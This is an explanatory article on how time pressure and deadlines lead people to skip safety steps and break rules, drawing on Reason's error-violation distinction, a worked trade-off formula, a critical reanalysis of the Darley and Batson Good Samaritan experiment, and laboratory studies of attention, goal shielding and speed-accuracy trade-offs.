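# Time pressure and deadlines as causes of rule-breaking and risky shortcuts

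## How a shortage of time can lead people to break rules

People who are short of time sometimes skip safety steps they know and would otherwise take. For example, a nurse may skip an identity check, a roofer may work unclipped because fetching the right anchor would take half an hour, or a driver may speed to make up a few minutes. Psychologists have looked for the effect in experiments, and accident investigators have found it in hospitals, on building sites, on railways and in cockpits. Drug regulators work to legal deadlines that raise a similar worry. More recently, researchers have set deadlines for AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. It is hard to establish how much the shortage of time itself is to blame, because hurried people are usually also busy, tired or badly equipped.

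A deadline is a fixed moment after which finishing is worth much less or brings a penalty. A person is under time pressure when they have less time than they know or feel they need to do the task properly. A deadline doesn't always create time pressure. In the experiment in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants had three, six or nine minutes to search the literature for the answer to a clinical question. In earlier work, the average search took 6.1 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the experimenters expected the three-minute limit to put people under time pressure on about 84% of questions, the six-minute limit on half of them and the nine-minute limit on 16%.

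How pressed people feel seems to depend on how large the shortage of time is relative to the length of the task. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) compared three models of perceived time pressure, based on the ratio between the time required and the time available, the difference between them, and the relative difference. The relative difference fitted people's ratings best, though participants were rating imagined pressure.

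*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) lists several ways that laboratory research has found people respond to a shortage of time: they work faster, attend only to what seems important, fall back on habit, or let the deadline pass. People short of time may also take a shortcut, a faster way of doing the task that omits a protective step. A workaround is a shortcut or improvisation that gets past an obstacle in the prescribed procedure, and people may use one even when they are not in a hurry. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) lists saving time as one of many purposes, along with making up for missing staff and poor equipment.

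### Errors and violations

The psychologist James Reason separated two kinds of unsafe act that look alike from outside. An error is an unintended failure. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule the person knows, without any wish to cause harm. Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, dates his interest in the distinction to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, which had both. On his reading, an operator let the reactor's power fall too low by a slip. The operators then shut down one safety system after another on purpose, hoping to complete an electrical test while they still had the chance. (The causes of the disaster remain in dispute, so it serves better as an illustration than as proof.)

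In Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), a slip is an action that does not go as planned, a lapse is a failure of memory, and a mistake is an action that goes as planned when the plan itself was wrong. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a lapse by a tanker driver. He had nearly finished filling his vehicle with flammable liquid when a telephone rang nearby. He closed the valves, answered the call, came back and drove off with the hose still attached, breaking a pipe and spilling about a tonne of liquid. If he had remembered the hose but driven off anyway because he was late for his next delivery, trusting it to pull free, the pipe would still have broken, but the act would have been a violation.

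A hurried person may fail to notice a rule, or may notice it and break it, and the remedies differ. HSE recommends reminders, such as a half-completed checklist left in plain view, to prevent lapses. For habitual violations, it recommends better monitoring, fewer unnecessary rules, and an explanation of the rules that remain. The causes also seem to differ. According to *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants*, violations have more to do with attitudes and other social and psychological factors, while errors have more to do with weaknesses in processing information.

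The line between errors and violations is not sharp. A person can break a rule on purpose because they have misjudged the danger, so the act is both a violation and a mistake. Reason puts the later steps at Chernobyl in this class. HSE warns that investigators often treat mistakes by badly trained staff as violations. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, defines a violation as a deliberate act but lists "unintentional" as one of six types, for cases where someone misunderstood the rule. Below, breaking a rule counts as an error if the person did not know or did not notice the rule.

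*Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a paper on surgery, describes almost all violations as well intended, and gives the example of a surgeon who keeps operating despite knowing that a glove has a hole in it. Many violations do no harm, but Reason argues that they leave less room for a later error. For example, driving at 100 mph may not injure anyone until the driver misjudges a distance. If so, hurry can contribute to harm in two ways, by prompting the violation and by making the later error more likely.

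### What usually comes along with time pressure

Workload is the hardest factor to separate from time pressure, because questionnaires on workload usually ask about hurry as well. Experimenters can vary time pressure and task difficulty independently. In *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions*, each raised the workload that participants reported, and there was no statistical evidence that either changed the effect of the other. Time pressure most strongly affected how rushed people felt, while difficulty most strongly affected how much thinking they had to do. A hospital survey that links "workload" to rule-breaking may therefore reflect the effect of either one.

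Fatigue builds up over hours or weeks, and only rest removes it, so a tired worker is still tired after a deadline is extended. Fatigue also feels different from time pressure. Long stretches of hard work wear people down, but Maule and Summers cite an experiment in which a deadline made people more energetic as well as more anxious.

Fear of punishment can give employees a reason to cut corners if they expect a reprimand for lateness, or a reason not to if they expect one for cutting corners. In both cases, that fear may cause behavior that an observer attributes to time pressure. Separating the two effects would require changing the penalty while keeping the available time the same.

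Some tasks cannot be done within the rules, however much time people have. Reason describes railway shunters in Britain, whose rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Sometimes the coupling was too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of contact, so the shunter had to be standing between the wagons to join them. The case of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, is closer to a shortage of time, because the ship had two officers to supervise three widely spaced operations. Such cases often involve production pressure, meaning pressure from an organisation to put output or schedule ahead of other aims, including safety.

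Workers often break rules that they could follow if they had more time. HSE cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought they could not finish the work on time if they followed every rule. This was the workers' opinion rather than a measurement, and they had little reason to speak well of the rules, which 80% of them saw mainly as a way to pin blame. Still, such a high figure makes it hard to attribute the rule-breaking to a few careless people.

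### Three explanations

According to the trade-off account, people weigh the benefit of finishing on time against the possible harm from the shortcut. Reason lists saving time and meeting a deadline among the benefits, and accidents, injury, punishment and the disapproval of friends among the drawbacks. He adds that the benefits are immediate, while the drawbacks seem remote. If this account is right, simply reminding people of the rule should change little, because they already knew it and considered it when deciding. A reminder that includes new information, such as the presence of an inspector on site, should do more. Extra time should work well, because people no longer need the shortcut to finish once the safe procedure fits into the time available.

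Attention narrowing is the idea that pressure reduces the range of information a person takes in or interprets. The closest laboratory finding in Maule and Summers is filtering, in which people process what they consider important and ignore the rest. They also report two proposed reasons why time pressure harms performance in general: stress distracts people, and tracking the time uses up mental capacity. Reason lists being in a hurry among the conditions in which an inspector misses a defect. If a person overlooks the rule, or the sign of danger that should call it to mind, they never decide to break the rule, so what looks like a violation is an error. A well-timed reminder that is hard to miss should then help a good deal. More time should also help, because the person can look around again.

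Goal shielding is the suppression of competing goals while a person pursues one they are committed to. It helps people finish tasks, but it is dangerous when the suppressed goal is safety. The person still knows the rule, but for the moment it doesn't motivate them, and they don't stop to weigh it against anything. A reminder should therefore have a weak or brief effect unless it is strong enough to interrupt the task. More time should help less than the trade-off account implies, because commitment to finishing can outlast the deadline that produced it. This last prediction is uncertain, because a later deadline might also weaken the commitment.

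Giving people more time is therefore a poor test of these explanations, since any of them could account for some improvement. Reminders distinguish between them better, but still imperfectly, because a notice beside a machine both brings the rule to mind and shows workers that management cares about it, which may raise the penalty they expect. More than one explanation can also apply to the same person at the same time.

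### The trade-off as a formula

The trade-off account is the easiest to write down. A shortcut pays the agent, meaning whoever is doing the task, when

(rise in the chance of finishing on time) × (value of finishing) > (chance of an accident) × (loss) + (chance of being caught) × (penalty)

Here, the chance of an accident means the extra chance that the shortcut adds, and the loss means the part that the agent bears.

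Suppose that finishing on time is worth 100 to the agent, and that a shortcut is certain to achieve this but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would lose the agent 50,000. There is no penalty for breaking the rule. The expected loss from the shortcut is 50,000 ÷ 1,000 = 50. With time to spare, the agent will finish either way, so the shortcut gains nothing and isn't worth the risk. When there is too little time for the safe procedure, the shortcut gains the full 100 for the same expected loss of 50, so it becomes worth taking even though the agent's values and the danger are unchanged. The shortcut is worth taking whenever the safe procedure has less than a 50% chance of finishing on time. At 70%, the shortcut gains 30, which is less than the expected loss, but at 40% it gains 60, which is more.

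Other people may bear much of the loss from an accident. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 and the total loss, including theirs, is 200,000, the expected cost is 200. A shortcut that gains the agent 100 is then harmful overall, assuming that nobody else gains from the job being on time. A penalty can deter the agent, but it has to be large when detection is rare. If the agent's own expected loss from an accident is 50, the shortcut still leaves a net gain of 50, so a penalty with a 1 in 10 chance of being imposed would have to exceed 500. Agents may also misjudge the risk. An agent who would lose 50,000 in an accident but believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 sees an expected cost of 5, and will take the shortcut if it improves the chance of finishing on time by more than five percentage points.

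The formula is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and few people on a building site do this calculation. But it shows that hurry could lead to rule-breaking even without stress, panic or inattention, so in principle it could apply to an AI agent too.

There is little evidence on how much penalties matter in practice. Reason reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which a model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20% of the variation in rule-breaking. Another model, built on four factors including the opportunity to work in a better way and the quality of planning, accounted for 64%, and adding punishment raised this only to 67%. Reason concludes that policing brings marginal gains. However, the comparison overstates the second model's advantage, because one of its four factors was workers' own estimates of how likely they were to do things such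 as break rules, which is close to what the model was meant to predict.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on hurry and rule-breaking draws on experiments, records of behaviour and accident reports. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets less time, so fatigue or staffing is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. The main weakness of experiments is that participants have little at stake. Experimenters cannot let anyone risk a fatal fall, and Maule and Summers note that most laboratory work on time pressure and decisions has students make hypothetical choices between apartments or between gambles.

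Records of behaviour, such as hospital logs, inspection counts and flight data, show what people did in real work, often across many cases. But nobody assigned the time pressure at random. A ward that is short of time is probably also short of staff and full of sicker patients, and an analysis can adjust only for the differences that somebody recorded. Records also tend to leave out what the person knew. *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting* covers 2,563 incidents and near misses around surgery, for which staff gave 4,346 causes. They reported that a standard operating procedure (SOP) was "not followed" 702 times and "not known" 245 times, and they chose a mistake or forgetting 669 times. The label "SOP not followed" does not show whether the person skipped the procedure on purpose.

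Accident reports come closest to showing why a person broke a rule. Investigators interview witnesses, recover recordings and reconstruct the last minutes, and Reason observes that rarer and graver events tend to have more background information. The main weakness is selection. Investigators study the hurried crew that crashed but seldom the many that took the same shortcut and landed safely, so the reports cannot show how much hurry raises the risk. Knowing the outcome also tempts investigators to look no further than the last person who touched the controls. *Our first review*, a study of investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, classed about 46% of the root causes in the investigators' reports as staff behaviour, such as violations and lapses of concentration. Some of the reports included no other kind of cause.

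## The seminary students who were late for a talk

In December 1970, students at Princeton Theological Seminary walked one at a time through an alley where a man who looked as if he might be ill sat slumped in a doorway. The students thought they were between two parts of a study on religious education and careers. The man was part of the experiment, and the psychologists running it wanted to see who would actually help him. Darley and Batson (1973) reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* that 63% of the students with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with 10% of those who had just heard that they were late.

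Darley and Batson got the idea for their experiment from the parable of the Good Samaritan. A priest and a Levite (a temple assistant) pass by a man whom robbers have left half dead, but a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to look after him. Darley and Batson guessed that the priest and the Levite had busier schedules than the Samaritan and more religious matters on their minds. They predicted that hurried people would help less, and that thinking about religion and ethics would not make people help more. They also expected helping to depend on the kind of religious belief a person held.

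### What happened in the alley

Sixty-seven students filled in questionnaires about their religion, and 47 of them came back for the experiment. Darley and Batson left out four students who had become suspicious and three because something had gone wrong with the procedure, so the results cover 40 students.

Each student read a short passage and learned that he would give a talk of three to five minutes based on it, without notes. Some read the parable itself. The others read a passage about which jobs suit people with a seminary education. An assistant then explained that space was tight, drew a map to an office in the next building, and gave one of three instructions:

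- **High hurry:** the assistant looked at his watch and told the student that he was late, that the people next door had expected him a few minutes ago, and that he had better hurry.
- **Intermediate hurry:** the assistant next door was ready, so the student should go right over.
- **Low hurry:** it would be a few minutes before they were ready, but the student might as well head over.

The man in the doorway kept his head down and his eyes closed, and he coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. If the student stopped, the man said that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and would be fine after a few minutes' rest. He then rated the student's response without knowing which instruction or passage the student had received.

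The scale ran from 0 to 5. A student scored 0 for failing to notice that the man might need help, and 1 for noticing but offering nothing. Indirect help, such as telling the assistant in the next building, scored 2. Stopping to ask whether he needed help scored 3, and insisting on taking him indoors scored 4. Students scored 5 if they would not leave him, or if they insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as to the infirmary or for a coffee. Darley and Batson counted any score of 2 or more as help, and 16 of the 40 students helped by that measure.

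They published percentages and average scores rather than counts, but simple arithmetic recovers the number of students in each group.

| | Low hurry | Intermediate hurry | High hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to speak on the parable: students (average score) | 5 (3.8) | 10 (2.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| About to speak on jobs: students (average score) | 3 (1.7) | 12 (1.7) | 6 (0.5) |
| Students who helped | 5 of 8 (63%) | 10 of 22 (45%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

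### How much forty students can show

The low-hurry and high-hurry groups are small, partly because a mistake in the random assignment put too many students in the intermediate group. Darley and Batson had six combinations of hurry and topic, with between three and 12 students in each. For comparison, *Sharing the Space With the "Victim" Can Increase Help Rates* (Spagnolli, Masotina and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of 19 participants per condition in studies of helping.

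The researchers found that hurry had a statistically significant effect on both whether students helped and how much. A simpler check is to compare the ten students in a hurry, of whom one helped, with the other 30, of whom 15 did. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that if hurry made no difference, a gap at least this improbable would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one more of the ten hurried students had helped, the p-value would have been about 0.15, and few psychologists would have called the gap significant.

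The experiment gives reasonable evidence that hurry reduced helping, but a poor estimate of how much. Only one of the ten hurried students helped, so the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 2% to 40%. For the students with time to spare, it runs from about 31% to 86%. The true drop could therefore be much smaller than the observed drop from 63% to 10%.

The experiment is also known for the irony that students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan walked past a man in distress. Darley and Batson report that several of them stepped over him. However, only four of the students they analysed were both about to speak on the parable and in the high-hurry group. At least three of those four gave no help, but the group is too small to show much about seminarians in general.

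The evidence for the conclusion about the talk's topic is weaker. Ten of the 19 students preparing to speak on the parable helped (53%), against six of the 21 preparing to speak on jobs (29%). This difference was not significant (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.20). Darley and Batson concede that the results leaned towards an effect, but they also write that "Thinking about the Good Samaritan did not increase helping behavior", which does not follow from these results. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points fewer helpers among the parable speakers to about 49 points more, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a very large one. Even if the true rates were 53% and 29%, an experiment of this size would fail to find a significant difference more than half the time.

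Darley and Batson had predicted that the topic would make no difference, and they counted the non-significant result as confirming the prediction. But a small experiment will miss most effects that exist, so a prediction of no difference is easy to "confirm". Helping had a correlation of −0.37 with hurry and 0.25 with the parable, a less dramatic contrast than in the usual summary of the study, in which hurry matters and the parable doesn't.

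Anthony Greenwald published a reanalysis of the data in 1975, and the dispute has continued outside the journals. A short post on Eric Rasmusen's website, *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), accepts the finding about hurry but warns readers not to rely on the finding about the parable, because it looks wrong given the data.

The topic matters here because the parable was in effect a reminder of a norm, and a reminder should do more for people who overlook the man than for people who consider whether to stop and then walk on. However, a general reminder to help is weaker than one that draws attention to the doorway. The useful comparison would be between hurried students who had read the parable and hurried students who hadn't, but there were four who had and six who hadn't, and only one of the ten helped.

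Among the students with time to spare, the published averages imply that four of the five who were to speak on the parable helped, compared with one of the three who were to speak on jobs. Perhaps the parable made people more likely to help when they had time. Darley and Batson found no significant interaction between topic and hurry, but they were unlikely to find one with groups this small.

None of the measures of religious belief predicted whether a student would help. Among the 16 who did, those who saw religion as a search for meaning tended to score lower on the helping scale. Darley and Batson attributed this to students at the top of the scale, some of whom kept offering help after the man had said he was all right. A higher score therefore did not always mean more useful help. Strongly orthodox students were more likely to persist in this way. Darley and Batson's explanation is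 tentative, because they arrived at it after seeing the data and it rests on only 16 people.

### Failing to notice, or noticing and going on

Why did the hurried students walk past? Darley and Batson offer two explanations, and they think each was true of some students.

The first is that a student saw the man but did not realize, while passing, that he might need help. In the interviews afterwards, almost all of the hurried students mentioned him as possibly in need "on reflection", and some said that the thought had not occurred to them in the alley. Darley and Batson compare this to what the psychologist Edward Tolman called a "narrowing of the cognitive map", a form of attention narrowing in which a person sees the scene but doesn't interpret it. These students did not decide against helping, because they had not realized that the man might need help.

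The second explanation is that a student understood the scene, felt torn and kept going. Some students seemed agitated and anxious when they reached the next building. Darley and Batson point out that these students were hurrying to help the experimenter, who was relying on them to arrive. On this view, they failed to stop because they were torn between helping two people, not because they were callous.

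The conflict explanation is close to the trade-off account, except that the student is weighing an obligation to the experimenter rather than a personal gain from being on time. It fits less well with goal shielding, because a student who arrives upset about the man is still thinking about him, although the student might have put him out of mind for the few seconds it took to walk past.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many hurried students fit each explanation, and both explanations fit some of them. The ten hurried students scored seven points in total, four from the parable speakers and three from the jobs speakers. The one helper must therefore have scored between 2 and 4, which leaves three to five points for the other nine, who could each score only 0 or 1. So four to six students scored 0, for not noticing that the man might need help, and three to five scored 1,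 for noticing and doing nothing.

The ratings are shaky, though. The man had his head down and his eyes closed when he had to judge what a passer-by had noticed. Darley and Batson sometimes had to use the later questionnaire to tell a 0 from a 1, and by then the students had a motive to say they hadn't realised he might need help, because otherwise they would be admitting that they had left a sick man in a doorway. The averages also don't show how many of the unhurried students failed to notice his need, so nobody can tell whether hurry made students less likely to notice it or whether some would have missed it anyway.

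The scoring scale suggests that being torn between helping and arriving on time does not fully explain the students' behavior. A student who told the assistant about the man on arriving would have scored 2 and counted as a helper. That would have taken a few seconds and disappointed nobody, yet nine of the ten hurried students did not do even that. If a student was torn only because someone was waiting for him, he had little reason to stay silent once he had arrived. He may have been embarrassed at having walked past or busy thinking about his talk, but he may also not yet have understood what he had seen.

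The instructions make the explanations even harder to separate. The high-hurry students heard both that they were late and that someone was waiting for them, while the low-hurry students heard neither. The intermediate group heard that the assistant was ready for them but not that they were late, and 45% of them helped. This suggests that having someone waiting was not enough to stop most of the helping, though "ready for you" puts much less pressure on a person than "expecting you a few minutes ago".

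To decide between the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary how late people are separately from how much anyone depends on them. If people late for something unimportant still walked past, conflict with a duty to someone else could not be the main cause. If they stopped, and only people whom somebody needed walked past, the conflict explanation would gain a good deal. Batson and colleagues took up the question in a 1978 follow-up, *Failure to help when in a hurry: callousness or conflict?*

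### Later experiments

Researchers have since studied the question in other settings. Kozlov and Johansen (2010), in *Real Behavior in Virtual Environments*, used a simple video game to study helping under time pressure and the bystander effect, the tendency to help less when other people are present. A game lets an experimenter give every participant the same encounter and makes larger samples easier to collect. But walking past a game character does the character no harm, so a hurried player may feel less torn than a hurried seminarian did.

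*The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping behavior* describes an experiment with children aged four to six. Some heard a fast alarm and a ten-second countdown to their ride's departure. Others heard a calm alarm and learned that they had plenty of time. The experimenter then knocked over a box of crayons, apparently by accident. Duty to a waiting assistant could explain a drop in helping at Princeton, but not here, because no one was waiting for the child to do a job. A child might still choose not to help because stopping to pick up crayons could mean missing the ride.

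How people think about their time may matter as well as how much they have. In *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help*, people who recalled an occasion when giving time to others had not felt like a loss were more willing to help a friend. This fits the trade-off account, because people who don't see the time as lost have less reason not to help. However, the participants were stating what they would do for a friend, not deciding whether to help a stranger in front of them when they had an appointment to keep.

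In an experiment by Spagnolli and colleagues, a character in a virtual building called out that he was stuck and asked the participant to come and help. The researchers set no time limit so that time pressure would not affect the results, yet only 30 of the 62 participants went to help. They were much more likely to go if they were already inside the building. People often fail to help even without a time limit, so a hurried person's failure to help is not always due to the hurry. The call for help was also explicit, whereas the man in Princeton only coughed and groaned. An experiment that combined an explicit call with a time limit would be a good test of the first explanation. An unmistakable request should remove much of the effect of hurry if hurried people mainly fail to interpret an ambiguous scene, and less of it if they are torn between two obligations.

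Retellings of the Princeton study can look like additional evidence. For example, a teaching video by Wills and Van Bavel includes a graph of helping at each level of hurry, but the graph's values come from the 1973 article, according to the caption on JoVE, which hosts the video.

Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982), in *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, tested whether people who had read about the seminary study would see hurry as an important influence in similar situations. The readers generalised from it only weakly. They may well have made the fundamental attribution error, which is to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. But the study had only ten hurried students, one of whom helped, so some reluctance to generalise was reasonable.

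### A moral norm and a safety rule

The seminarians who walked past the man in the doorway did not break a rule in the way a nurse or a pilot might, because they had no procedure for dealing with him and no supervisor to check whether they followed one. Most people think that one should help a person in distress, but that norm doesn't specify, for example, how ill someone has to look or whether a quick question is enough. Darley and Batson deliberately made the man's condition ambiguous. He might have been drunk or even dangerous, so a student could accept the norm completely and still doubt that it applied.

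Safety procedures usually leave less doubt about whether a norm applies. A nurse who has to check a patient's identity before giving a drug knows when the check is due and has done it many times, so if she skips it, she is more likely than the students to have done so knowingly. But the danger is also harder for her to see than it was for the seminarians, who had a groaning man in front of them. Her patient usually looks well, and the drug is nearly always the right one.

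## Laboratory tasks with a time limit: attention, gambles and cheating

In the seminary experiment, the students who were late were also keeping someone waiting. A laboratory task can separate these two influences, because the experimenter can shorten the time allowed without changing anything else. Participants choose between gambles on a screen, sort strings of letters into words and non-words, or report the roll of a die. These experiments show fairly well how a time limit changes what people look at, but they are much less clear on whether it makes people take more risks or become less honest.

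### What people stop looking at

The idea that pressure narrows attention is older than most experiments on deadlines. Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, reviewed about 60 studies and argued that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues (pieces of information) that a person or animal uses. The studies covered hungry rats learning tasks, people typing from copy or sending telegraph messages, and people following a moving target while watching for signals at the edge of their view. When arousal was high, people tended to do better at the central task and worse at noticing signals at the edge. Easterbrook concluded that arousal redirects attention without changing the total amount.

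If he was right, the danger of hurrying depends on where the safety information is. An operator in a hurry will keep reading a gauge that the job requires, perhaps more closely than before, but may miss a warning light off to one side. But Easterbrook ran no experiments for the paper, and his subject was arousal, which hunger and fear also produce. A person can be short of time without being much aroused, so the effect of a time limit doesn't follow directly from his hypothesis.

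Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, varied the time available. They first used a computer simulation to find out how a person in a hurry should choose. It applied ten decision rules to choices between two, five or eight options, each with two, five or eight attributes. The most thorough rule multiplies an option's score on each attribute by that attribute's importance, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. A much simpler rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute. Another, called elimination by aspects, takes the attributes in order of importance and rejects any option that falls below a cutoff on the attribute being considered.

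The researchers counted the elementary steps in each rule, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and imitated a time limit by stopping the rule after 50, 100 or 150 steps. On their accuracy scale, the thorough rule with unlimited steps scores 1 and a random choice scores 0. In one type of problem, the 50-step limit cut the thorough rule's score from 1 to about 0.2, while the score for elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. With eight options and eight attributes, the thorough rule needs about 400 steps, so a severe limit stops it after it has fully evaluated a few options but before it has looked at the rest. Elimination by aspects has by then compared all the options on at least one attribute. A person with very little time therefore does better by ignoring most of the information from the start.

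To see whether people do this, Payne and colleagues had 16 students at Duke University make 40 choices each, half with no time limit and half with a limit of 15 seconds. Each choice was between four gambles paying up to $9.99, and at the end the experimenters played out one of the student's chosen gambles for real money. Twenty boxes on a screen hid the probabilities and payoffs. A box opened only while the cursor was on it, so the computer could log what each student read, in what order and for how long. Ten other students did the same task with a limit of 25 seconds.

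| Average per choice | No limit (16 students) | 15 seconds (same 16) | No limit (10 students) | 25 seconds (same 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds spent reading | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of reading time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

With 25 seconds, participants mostly gave up rereading, since 23 openings were still enough to see each of the 20 boxes once. With 15 seconds, they made fewer than 17 openings on average, so they must usually have chosen without seeing all the information. They also became more likely to compare the gambles on one outcome at a time instead of reading a whole gamble, which is roughly the approach the simulation results support. That shift was small and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and there was no sign of it with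 25 seconds.

Payne and colleagues suggest that as a time limit tightens, people first speed up, then filter information, and change their way of deciding only if that isn't enough. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing a group of 16 people with a group of ten, not from observing the same person go through the stages. The share of time spent on the most likely outcome also changed by only two or three percentage points. The broader finding has more support, since Pachur (2022) cites several later experiments in which people short of time relied more on rules that don't let a strength on one attribute make up for a weakness on another.

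Under the 15-second limit, the share of reading time participants spent on probabilities rose from 25% to 29%. This makes sense, because people who filter information keep what they think is important, and probabilities matter a great deal to the value of a gamble. Many safety steps are different, because the job will very probably turn out the same without them. A worker who filters by what the job needs may therefore drop the safety information early.

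The 15-second limit made choices worse mainly in the first 20 problems. By the last 20, participants had practised enough to do about as well with the limit as without it. This gives some reason to expect experienced workers to cope better with hurry than novices, at least when the things they have learned to skip are unimportant.

Many jobs have no fixed cutoff for a decision, but every minute of delay costs money. *When time is money* describes two experiments with this kind of pressure. People generally adapted to it, but under time pressure, those told to put accuracy first had a lower expected payoff than those told to put saving effort first. Perhaps they kept thinking after the delay was costing them more than further thought could gain.

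These results make attention narrowing harder to separate from the trade-off account. Someone with 15 seconds and 20 boxes has to choose which to leave unread. That choice is a trade-off, but they don't know what was in the boxes they skipped. Similarly, a hurried worker could sensibly decide not to look around, and then miss a hazard that they never decided to accept.

### Goals that crowd out other goals

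The evidence for goal shielding comes from experiments on how quickly people recognise words. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies of how activating one goal affects a person's other goals. *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Köpetz, 2007) describes the procedure, in which participants saw either a word for a goal or a neutral word, then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a real word. After seeing the word for one goal, people took longer to recognise words for their other goals, which suggests that those goals had become harder to bring to mind. The delay was longer for people who were more committed to the first goal.

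People in these studies differed in the goal they had in mind and how committed they were to it. None of the reported results concerns a time limit. A deadline might make people more committed to finishing, and stronger commitment might then make them think less about safety, but these studies support only the second step.

Shah and colleagues also found that people suppressed an alternative goal more when it served the same overall purpose as the active goal, and less when it helped them reach the active goal. The second finding suggests that a roofer who thinks of clipping on as part of finishing the roof is less likely to forget it than one who thinks of it as an interruption. *Internal security vs. external options*, a study of unethical acts that employees commit for their employer's benefit, cites earlier research showing that people are less likely to suppress goals they see as necessities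 than goals they see as aspirations. Both points imply that shielding need not suppress safety in particular.

Köpetz's own experiments measured something closer to behaviour. In one, people choosing lunch preferred foods that would save time for their other goals after a subtle reminder of those goals. In another, people strongly committed to eating were slower to recognise words about dieting, and they stopped limiting themselves to foods that suited a diet. This is a mild example of the goal shielding that may explain shortcuts. The lunch experiment suggests that a reminder can make people consider their other goals again, at least when their commitment to the current one isn't especially strong.

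Veling and van Knippenberg (2006), in *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, tested whether a simple plan has the same effect as a personal goal. Their 73 students first memorised six fruits and six animals. They then judged whether strings of letters were words, and had to press the space bar after three particular words, such as "peach", "melon" and "mango". The best performers could win a book token, so everyone had a reason to be quick. Students recognised the other three fruits in 698 milliseconds on average, compared with 668 for the animals and 672 for the three target fruits. Those who slowed down most on the other fruits tended to press the space bar fastest (a partial correlation of −0.28), as one would expect if suppressing distractions helps people carry out a plan.

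The 30-millisecond delay could also arise because a student who sees "grape" needs a moment to check that it isn't on the list, whereas "lion" is obviously not on it. The quick responses to the target fruits are some evidence against this explanation, although a match may be faster to confirm than a near miss. In either case, recognising "grape" slightly late is very different from forgetting a safety rule.

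Researchers also disagree about what causes the slowing. *Inhibition in goal systems* (2008) proposes that it comes from memory, because retrieving one item makes related items harder to retrieve, as happens with ordinary word lists. There is also reason for caution about experiments that activate a goal with a word. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) tried to reproduce a famous finding that words such as "strive" and "attain" improve performance on a demanding task. They found no effect in 98 people, or in another 66 after adding a delay that was supposed to strengthen it. They were testing a finding about performance, not suppression, so their results don't refute Shah and colleagues.

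People who have made a decision and are planning how to carry it out may also take in less of their surroundings. In three experiments, Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) showed people random words during a computer task. Those still weighing up a decision later remembered the words better than those in a frame of mind for carrying one out. If this holds outside the laboratory, a crew that has settled on a plan could be slower to notice evidence against it, even with plenty of time.

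### Speed against accuracy

People usually answer less accurately when they answer sooner. The standard mathematical account is the diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978). It applies to quick choices between two answers, such as whether an X-ray of a weld shows a crack. In the model, a person takes in unreliable evidence a little at a time and keeps a running total, which goes up with evidence for one answer and down with evidence for the other. The person responds when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold.

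Suppose that the total starts at 0, that the threshold for the correct answer is at +a and the threshold for the wrong one is at −a. On average, the total moves towards the correct answer at a rate v, called the drift, and random noise of a fixed size (one unit of variance per unit of time) pushes it both ways. Then

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

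The formula for average time follows from the one for accuracy. The total ends at +a when the answer is right and at −a when it is wrong, so its average end point is a × (share right − share wrong). The accuracy formula gives tanh(av) for that difference in shares. The noise averages to zero, so the average end point also equals the drift, v, multiplied by the average time. The average time is therefore (a/v) × tanh(av).

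With a drift of 1 and thresholds at ±1, people are right 88% of the time and take an average of 0.76 units of time per decision. If they halve the threshold to 0.5, the average time falls to 0.23, a saving of about 70%, but their error rate more than doubles, from 12% to 27%. Raising the threshold to 2 would increase accuracy to 98% and the average time to 1.93, so each further gain in accuracy takes longer.

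This explains why it can be reasonable to accept more mistakes when time is short. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.53 units of time per decision and prevents about 15 mistakes in every 100 decisions. An inspector with all afternoon should take the extra time, but one with 200 welds to check before the shift ends might then leave dozens unexamined, and some of those could be cracked.

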